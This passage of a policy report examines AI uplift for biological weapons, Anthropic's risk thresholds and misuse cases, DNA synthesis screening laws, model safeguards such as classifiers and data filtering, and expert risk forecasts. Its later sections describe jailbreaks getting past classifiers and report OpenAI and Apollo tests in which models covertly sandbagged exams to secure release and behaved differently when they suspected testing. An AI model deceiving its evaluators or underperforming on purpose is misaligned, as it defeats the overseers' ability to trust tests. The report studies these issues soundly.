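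Even if an AI model beat virologists in a fair test, that would not establish how much it helps the people legislators usually have in mind, who are not virologists. Experts write the test questions in technical language and can recognise a wrong answer. A novice may not know what to ask, and may spend days following a wrong answer that was stated confidently. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason test scores could overstate how much AI helps beginners.

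In a planning exercise, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave participants up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. This is the right comparison for measuring how much the model helps. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had eight to ten people each and the accountancy firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven developers that July and credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

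In groups that small, one unusually able recruit can noticeably change the average. A grader can also give high marks to a plan that would fail in the laboratory. The planning studies from 2023 and 2024 that found no clear benefit from AI are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models far weaker than today's.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. Their five tasks together modelled how someone might produce a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the volunteers had to choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

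The researchers randomly assigned 76 volunteers to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each volunteer was in, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success in advance.

That measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

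The range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73% of the time. The trial therefore doesn't prove that chatbots do not help novices, but it is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virologists within a summer.

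The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

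Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model to estimate AI's effect on a typical task. AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4 or so, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect (a value of 1) and a lower chance of success (values below 1), but the model gave an 85.5% probability that AI made success more likely. The researchers did this analysis after the fact because so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

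Between the second and eighth weeks, the volunteers who had AI grew less convinced that it was helping, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. People who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used them lightly, which suggests that more access alone would not have been enough.

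It is uncertain how much of this applies to the models of late 2026. Newer models answer technical questions better, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. But a novice who cannot recognise a wrong answer would have the same difficulty with a newer model, unless it made very few mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. Their trial shows that a high test score can come with a small practical gain, but not how large the gain would be with a much higher score.

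### What a modest uplift would justify

Suppose that the estimate of 1.4 applied to real attacks, that every attacker used AI, and that AI had no effect on how many people tried. Ten of every fourteen successful attacks would then have succeeded without AI, so a rule that denied attackers all help from AI could prevent the other four, or about 29%. If the true figure were 2.62, the top of the interval, the rule could prevent about 62%. If AI made no difference or hindered attackers, the rule would prevent no attacks.

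Whether 29% is enough depends mostly on how bad the attacks would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are twenty attempts in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success without AI and 1.4% with it. The expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.28. If each success killed ten people, AI would add less than one expected death, and restrictions that slowed medical research would be very hard to defend. If each success started a pandemic that killed a million people, AI would add 80,000 expected deaths. A small uplift can therefore justify a law against AI help with the most dangerous contagious pathogens without justifying limits on biology in general.

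The weakest assumption is that AI would not change how many people attempt an attack. A chatbot might encourage someone who would otherwise have given up before starting. In the trial, a larger share of the AI group began tasks, which is slight evidence of this effect, but the volunteers were paid to attend and had no wish to hurt anyone. A laboratory trial cannot measure how many would-be attackers AI encourages.

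### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to decide how to release a model long before anyone can run an eight-week trial on it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon.

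In its Transparency Hub, which summarises tests of each model, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities and concludes that it does not reach the higher threshold, CB-2. The company has not shown, however, that a beginner with Opus 5.5 could make a weapon. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, another recent model, it says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the CB-1 threshold. It applies the stricter safeguards anyway, and has extended the CB-1 label to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model released in October.

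The company has followed this policy since at least 2025. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons, and that it released the model under tighter protections. The Boston volunteers used Opus 4, among other models. Their trial could not rule out meaningful help either, so its null result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong.

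For CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who tested the model. They found that Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misdescribed research after relying on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise failed to notice. Anthropic gives these weaknesses as reasons why the model cannot replace a leading specialist, but unnoticed errors would surely hinder a beginner even more, which is a reason to doubt that the model fully deserves its CB-1 label.

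The CB-2 decision has been closer for other models. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card that also covers Mythos 5, Anthropic kept Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The technology news site The Next Web, in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 could offer a would-be weapon maker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

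A model can do all this and stay below CB-2 because of how Anthropic words the threshold. The wording changed in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' policy tracker entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires the model to substitute for world-leading expertise throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a weakening, because a model could greatly help attackers in other ways and no longer meet the threshold. He seems to be right about the wording, since Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 sounds much like what the older text was meant to cover.

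*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the newer Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the probing, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that on one automated test, the human participants had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, which could have made the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic let outsiders examine an almost finished version for other dangers but disclosed no such check for chemical and biological ones.

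Sceptics are right that developers judge their own tests, which can bias the results in either direction. A company may gain attention by describing its product as dangerously powerful, but it also loses business when it restricts a model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it accepted blocked requests to avoid a possible catastrophe. Having accepted this at CB-1, the company has a reason to avoid the further restrictions that might follow from CB-2. Independent testers would help with either bias, but they would also need the power to set the threshold, or the developer could still move it.

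### What Anthropic found its users doing

Tests cannot show whether anyone wants AI's help with a biological weapon. Anthropic described five cases from its own services in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) and said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

In May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research at a military research institute. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Anthropic's investigators connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. They banned the accounts and informed the authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator regained access within days and later sent sensitive biology questions to other models that refused less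 often. The research went ahead, and Claude helped edit some of its results.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters had limited this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the models' help to be mostly clerical. A third user drafted a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour with Claude Opus 5. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases concerned toxins that might lead to medicines or to weapons. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to keep its descriptions of the toxins vague in official progress reports.

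All five cases involved working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm, and it is not known whether anyone was trying to make a weapon. Anthropic describes research plans, data analysis and paperwork, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its claims. Anthropic closed accounts, but at least one group regained access.

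These cases are not a representative sample of misuse. Anthropic chose its most notable ones. In a separate search, it examined thirty days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A lone amateur who asked cautious questions could have escaped notice.

Still, the users Anthropic found had training, laboratories and in some cases government support, unlike the volunteers in Boston. A trial of novices can't show how much AI would help such people. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5, it judged that the model gave limited help to people who lacked the ability to make biological weapons, but it was less certain about people with expertise.

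State-backed research also weakens the premise that the state can deter or arrest a biological attacker. A scientist whose government funds the work has little to fear from another country's police. A law could still apply to the company that supplies the AI model, but it would be much less effective if developers elsewhere ignored it, as would a law against superintelligence.

### Whether laboratory skill will remain a barrier

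Many sceptics expect most attackers to fail for lack of practical skill and materials, whatever a chatbot can explain. Much of what biologists know is tacit, meaning they learn it by watching and practising and find it hard to put into words. The Boston trial gives this view considerable support. About 94% of the volunteers failed to complete the core tasks, and volunteers found videos more useful than any chatbot. Their job was also easier than an attacker's would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project.

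In other ways the volunteers had a harder job than an attacker would. They had only eight weeks, and could not study outside the sessions or ask another person for advice. An attacker might spend years on the work and recruit someone who already knew how to do it.

The trial also gave sceptics reason to worry, because more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells with no teacher. Specialists had expected this to be difficult for beginners because it depends on tacit skill. The AI users had more trouble assembling DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies. A better model could correct these analytical mistakes without improving anyone's manual skills. Hong and colleagues mention that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make significantly fewer such errors. If so, some of the barrier that the trial measured came from the weaknesses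 of mid-2025 models and may already be lower.

Automation might also reduce the need for manual skill. An AI agent could plan the work and check the results while laboratory machines handled the samples. The trial did not test this arrangement, and its report says the estimate should not be applied to it. Automation would not supply the materials, however, and an amateur would still have to hire an automated laboratory or buy the equipment. Hiring one would require a company to accept the job, which would give regulators another chokepoint. Buying the equipment would require money and enough knowledge to keep it running. A state laboratory would have both, but it would also have trained staff, so it would need the machines much less.

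## Tests of the controls that a biosecurity law would require

Someone with a plan and some laboratory skill still needs genetic material, which laboratories usually order from a company. A biosecurity law would probably require those companies to screen synthesis orders and AI developers to put safeguards on their models. Some DNA suppliers and AI developers already use these controls voluntarily, so researchers have been able to test how well they work.

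### How a supplier checks an order

DNA synthesis companies make and ship DNA molecules to match the sequences their customers send. In 2002 scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically, which showed that the same technology could produce a pathogen. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private groups responded, and by the mid-2000s they had developed screening software that companies could choose to use.

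The software searches each order for *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. One free program, the Common Mechanism, combines several methods. According to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it looks for known sequences of concern and also finds the organism that the order most closely matches, to check whether that organism is a regulated pathogen.

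A match does not prove that an order is dangerous, because harmful viruses have harmless relatives with similar genes, and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order genes from the harmful ones. So a member of staff looks into the customer. Gammack, who heads a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier investigates the buyer, the buyer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Guidance from the US health department, HHS (2023), also covers the makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. HHS advises companies to verify a customer's legitimacy before selling a machine that could make a sequence of concern.

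After a sale, records let investigators find out who ordered the relevant DNA if an outbreak looks deliberate. They also let an auditor check whether the supplier did the screening it claims to have done. A buyer who knows that the records exist will expect a higher chance of punishment, the *p* in Becker's inequality.

Most of the cost of screening comes from false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and ten of them are dangerous. Its software flags 95% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would then investigate about 1,000 harmless orders and nine or ten dangerous ones, so over 99% of the orders they investigate would be harmless. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes that typical screening produces many false positives, which require expensive human review.

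Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and sometimes means turning business away, so a competitor that skips it can win the order. Beal and Alexanian call this a collective action problem in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025), in which responsible companies pay for everyone's safety and lose customers to those that don't. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common screening protocol, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system.

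### Tests of the suppliers and of their software

In 2023 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, tested that honour system. With the FBI's knowledge, the team ordered pieces of a regulated pandemic virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of the suppliers shipped them.

The team had designed the orders to be hard to catch, so the audit doesn't show that 36 companies would have sold the whole virus to anyone who openly asked for it. But a competent attacker wouldn't ask openly either. Screening was voluntary at the time. The audit tested the suppliers' software, the staff who reviewed its warnings, and the decision to ship, so a company with good software could still have failed.

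A study led by Microsoft researchers and published in *Science* in October 2025 tested only the screening software. Wittmann and colleagues used AI design tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Most such programs check for similarity to known harmful sequences, and some of the four missed many of the altered versions. After the developers wrote a fix, the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions that the researchers judged most likely to still work.

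The whole study took place on computers. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and that the screening companies had released their fixes before the paper came out. This is an encouraging case of people finding a weakness and repairing it before anyone is known to have exploited it. But the 97% describes particular software against particular design tools, and both will change, so it will not last without further work. The article compares screening to maintenance, which somebody must pay for every year.

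These two tests found different problems. Better software can fix the one in the *Science* paper, but it can't help at a company that doesn't install it or whose staff ignore its warnings. Suppose that nine out of ten suppliers use software that catches 97% of dangerous orders, and the tenth does no screening. The system would stop about 87% (0.9 × 0.97) of attackers who picked a supplier at random, but none who knew which supplier didn't screen. Against an informed attacker, the industry's screening is only as effective as its weakest supplier's, which is the best argument for making screening compulsory.

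### The American policy of November 2026

The United States had a partial rule from 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US agency for health emergencies, scientists who took federal money for life sciences research had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers were to check each order in windows of 200 nucleotides, with stricter requirements due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that suppliers would then have to catch sequences that were dangerous because of what they did, even if they resembled nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

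By then the framework was already due for replacement. President Trump had ordered a new one in May 2025, and the White House published it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The new framework, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements.

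Anyone who receives federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Its screening software must be verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, before use. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and, much as the MIT team did, send test orders to see whether screeners and suppliers catch them.

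A benchtop synthesiser must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This extends screening to synthesis that no supplier can see.

The penalties fall mainly on funding recipients. A violation can cost them their funding immediately and make them ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so the penalty (*s* in Becker's inequality) is very large for a research university, which gives it a strong reason to supervise its laboratories.

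The policy does not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals that take no federal money, so for them *s* is zero. The man with the chatbot at the start of this report would be screened only if he ordered from a supplier that screened everyone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative expects that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do this, but nothing requires it, and suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

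Biosecurity specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese news article based on *Science*'s reporting, welcomed the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder and hoped it would push suppliers to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and only to newly made benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to, so the many machines already in laboratories can stay there.

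Gronvall also thinks that screening is only one tool among many, since people can make a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. Her objection to relying on screening alone would apply equally to a stricter law.

### What Congress could add

A future president could revise NSTM-6 without Congress, but a statute would be harder to undo and could cover private buyers. The most detailed proposal is S. 3741, U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

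| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| Which orders | 50 nucleotides or more | Commerce Department to decide |
| How officials check | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers | Audits, with test orders at random intervals |
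| Records | At least eight years | No period stated |
| Penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |
| Status | Takes full effect in October 2027 | In committee |

The bill would also create a confidential system for suppliers to share information about suspicious orders, and would require them to prioritize sequences that could cause a pandemic. Commerce would have to update its rules at least every two years.

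Whether a maximum fine of $750,000 deters suppliers depends on how often auditors catch offenders. Suppose a supplier saves $100,000 a year by not screening and has a 10% chance of being caught. Its expected penalty is at most $75,000, so it still profits by not screening. If frequent test orders raise that chance to 20%, the maximum expected penalty doubles to $150,000, which is more than it saves. A supplier that was caught would also lose its federally funded customers, and a court could order it to comply. The random tests probably matter more than the size of the fine, but the bill sets aside no money for them.

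The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197, which members of both parties introduced on 31 August 2026 and which went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Its stated purpose extends to "interstate and foreign commerce", whereas the Senate bill, S. 3741, covers companies that sell to people in the United States, so a supplier with only foreign customers would fall outside it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative thinks each bill has strengths and wants Congress to combine them into one that covers every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, whether its customers are American or foreign. It hopes for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

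A more modest bill, H.R. 3029, has advanced further, reaching the Senate in July 2026. According to BillTrack50, it would authorise $5 million a year until 2031 for NIST's work on screening. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards. The bill could help with Endy's worry about money, but a supplier that ignored the standards would face no penalty. California is considering a compulsory law, AB 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but thinks that rules that differ from state to state would be hard to administer.

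Unusually, the industry that would have to obey these rules supports them. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the companies that endorse S. 3741. Established suppliers that already pay for screening would benefit from a law that made their cheaper rivals pay too, so their commercial interest coincides with the public interest here. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that the companies might come to control the rules meant for them.

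AI companies joined the campaign in June 2026. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces an appeal, published on 3 June, for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) says the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security experts and leaders of DNA companies. Semafor reported the signatories' claim that AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on many questions. Three weeks later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to the White House and quoted their warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode".

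The AI executives were asking Congress to regulate other companies' products. If they are right that knowledge is getting easier to obtain, the sale of materials becomes a more important point of control, even if, as a cynic could say, the request places no burden on them and draws attention away from their own models. Their appeal also suggests that refusals and filters on AI models won't be enough, since the people who build those safeguards evidently want another barrier behind them.

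Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins argues that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to screen. But the rules would not affect a supplier that sold only to customers elsewhere.

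### Safeguards inside and around an AI model

Developers have four main ways to limit what a model contributes to a biological attack.

The oldest control is refusal training, in which the developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The knowledge stays in the model, however, and users keep finding *jailbreaks*, inputs that get the model to answer anyway.

Developers therefore add *classifiers*, separate AI models that read the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and block anything that appears dangerous. Anthropic published a test of this approach, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in January 2025. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts against its model from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased the computing needed to run the model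 by about 24%.

A 4.4% success rate is less reassuring when someone can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, fifty attempts would have about a 90% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts are not independent, because similar ones tend to fail for the same reason. A developer can also close the account of someone who keeps triggering the classifier, so monitoring matters as much as the filter. However, one of the groups that Anthropic banned in 2026 regained access within days.

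The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to measure progress by how long its experts need to break a safeguard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts took about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of biological misuse requests on the earlier model, and more than seven hours on the later one. The institute had found such a jailbreak in every system it had tested. A beginner who had already failed at the laboratory work might well give up long before seven hours, but a state-backed team would not. These safeguards therefore mostly hinder the people whom the Boston trial found least able to use what they learned.

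Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out documents that might help with biological weapons, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The filtered models did poorly on questions about such weapons and about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tested the safeguard by training the filtered models further on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of the missing material. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times better than earlier safeguards added after training.

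The paper reports that filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the conversation. The models were also tiny compared with frontier models, and a much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Tests on small models can't settle whether it would, and Yudkowsky distrusts experiments on weak systems for much the same reason. Here, though, researchers could repeat the test on a larger model and would survive if the filter failed.

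Managed access applies mostly to biological design tools. The developer keeps the tool on a controlled server and lets approved researchers use it there, perhaps with tighter rules for work on dangerous pathogens. This resembles the customer check at a DNA supplier and would have similar costs. It is rare because most design tools are open-weight. Some developers filter the training data instead. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, but other researchers later restored part of the missing ability with further training.

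### Models that no one can recall

Publishing a model's parameters weakens each of these controls. Users can remove most of the model's tendency to refuse through further training. A classifier protects a model only while the developer runs both on its own servers, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier. Managed access ends once the parameters are public. Publication weakens data filtering least, because users can't extract knowledge that the model never learned, but a determined user with the right documents could try to add it.

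The value of safeguards on closed models also depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. Taken literally, this means that a perfect safeguard on every closed model would keep a given capability from attackers for about three months, after which they could download an open model that has it.

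That reading is too pessimistic in some ways. Epoch measured general capability, and a model can match a rival at coding without matching it at virology, particularly if its developer filtered the training data. The largest open models also need expensive hardware, though an attacker could rent it. And three months is an average, so the gap may be much longer for some capabilities. But if the gap stays close to three months, a law that requires classifiers on closed models and ignores open ones would not protect anyone for long.

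A legislature could forbid the release of open models above some level of biological capability, or require developers to filter their training data first. Either rule would constrain only developers that the government could punish. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. An American law could stop those companies from selling services in the United States, but it could not stop Americans from downloading a model hosted abroad. An agreement between governments would help, and the Chinese government presumably wants to avoid a pandemic as much as the American government does.

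Dean Ball, who is willing to accept imperfect defences, told Wiblin that he entered AI policy partly to defend open models, because he worried about a few companies controlling the technology. He thinks that if one AI company grew to be worth $50 trillion, its power over everyone else would be a serious problem, and that widely available models would reduce that power. He would ask open developers only for precautions that cost little and barely affect performance, and data filtering appears to fit that description quite well. While in government, he also helped update the DNA screening framework, which is consistent with his expectation that dangerous models will get out.

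Synthesis screening does not have this weakness, because it works the same way whichever model the attacker used. It would also hinder an AI system that had escaped its operators and tried to order a pathogen, although a superintelligence might find ways around screening that no human attacker would find.

### What experts expected the controls to achieve

No one can run an experiment to measure how many pandemics a law prevents. Instead, for *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (July 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people.

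The median expert at the time put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI models matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It fell to 0.4% for a scenario in which governments also required synthesis screening and AI companies put strong safeguards on proprietary models.

On these figures AI multiplies the risk by five, adding 1.2 percentage points, and the controls remove 1.1 of them, or about 92% of the increase. The difference becomes more obvious over a decade:

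| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI capability | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| With the capability and no new controls | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| With the capability and both controls | 0.4% | 3.9% |

Each epidemic in the question kills at least 100,000 people, so cutting the yearly risk by 1.1 percentage points would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average. If the epidemic killed ten million, the same cut would save 110,000 a year. Few regulations save as many lives, even if the experts' estimate of the cut was ten times too high.

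They could easily have been wrong by that much. Deliberate pandemics have no track record from which to calculate a rate, and people are bad at telling a 0.3% chance from a 0.03% one. Subtracting one median from another can also mislead, because the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the next. The 1.1-point difference is therefore not necessarily the reduction that any single expert expected.

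Forecasters' record on related questions is mixed. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. Before the Boston laboratory trial, experts and forecasters in a different survey overestimated how much AI would help the volunteers and how well the volunteers would do without it. Someone who corrected for these errors would expect AI to reach dangerous test scores sooner, but would expect fewer successful attacks to result.

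The estimate for the controls is probably the most optimistic of the three, because it assumes that they work. In the MIT audit, screening caught only two of 38 orders, and safeguards on proprietary models don't prevent misuse of an open model released three months later. If the controls removed only half as much risk as the experts expected, the yearly risk would be 0.95%, or about 9% over a decade. That is much lower than the 14% without the controls, but still well above the risk before AI.

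Even if the controls had their full effect, the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would still be 0.4% a year. If that never changed, the chance of at least one such epidemic over a century would be about 33%. By the experts' estimates, most of that remaining risk is unrelated to AI, and an epidemic of that size is far short of human extinction. The survey is therefore evidence that ordinary regulation could greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't measure how regulation would affect an existential one.

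### What the controls cost researchers

Nearly everyone who orders DNA or asks an AI model about viruses is doing legitimate work, so legitimate users bear most of the inconvenience of the controls. Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to greatly increase the workload of research institutions' biosafety officers. A laboratory whose order triggers a false alarm may have to wait while the supplier investigates. Requiring suppliers to screen shorter stretches of DNA will probably cause more false alarms, because shorter stretches are more likely to also appear in harmless organisms.

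S. 3741 includes measures to limit these burdens. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. The bill would also exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and have the Commerce Department help suppliers with orders whose screening results were ambiguous. These measures should work well for a large university but help less with a start-up or an independent scientist, who would go through the full check every time. Those customers also look the most like the lone attacker the law is meant to stop, so it is hard to see how to spare them the full check without weakening the screening.

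Restrictions on AI models could be more burdensome, since they affect people who never order anything dangerous. The Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds and more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, the cost of producing a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422 a gram. A filter that blocked requests about laboratory methods in general would have blocked work like this. Limiting the filter to a short list of contagious pathogens would avoid that problem, but would still hinder vaccine developers working on those pathogens.

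A chatbot's filter cannot identify those vaccine researchers, but they could identify themselves to the developer and, once verified, get a version with fewer restrictions, just as a DNA supplier fills an order for a known laboratory. Both the developer and the supplier would need a way to confirm customers' identities. The public version could then keep a strict filter without blocking serious research. However, the developer would have to trust an institution's word about its own staff, and every working scientist whom Anthropic found asking troubling questions in 2026 had a profession that could have passed such a check.

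## What incidents and evaluations show about overseeing advanced AI

Screening DNA orders and banning chatbot accounts work by identifying a person, but controlling an advanced AI system requires someone to notice that the system itself is going wrong while they can still stop it. Most legal duties on frontier developers therefore assume that tests reveal the danger, that their staff notice incidents, and that the staff promptly tell someone who can act. All three assumptions failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the company has since published much of what happened.

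### What a passed test is worth

Some tests measure what a model can do, while others measure how it behaves when it has a chance to break the rules. A good result on a test of behaviour can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, put OpenAI's models in more than 180 artificial situations where they could act covertly. For instance, a model might learn from a planted document that scoring too well on an exam would prevent its release, and then get answers wrong on purpose. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%.

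The researchers could not rule out that some of the thirtyfold drop came from o3 recognising the tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found that believing this made the models take covert actions less often, while believing the opposite made them do so more often. The researchers had also designed the situations to tempt the models, so neither percentage shows how often o3 deceived its ordinary users.

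Some invented numbers show how much evaluation awareness can matter to a regulator. She starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Safe models pass her test 95% of the time, and dangerous models that cannot recognise the test pass 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

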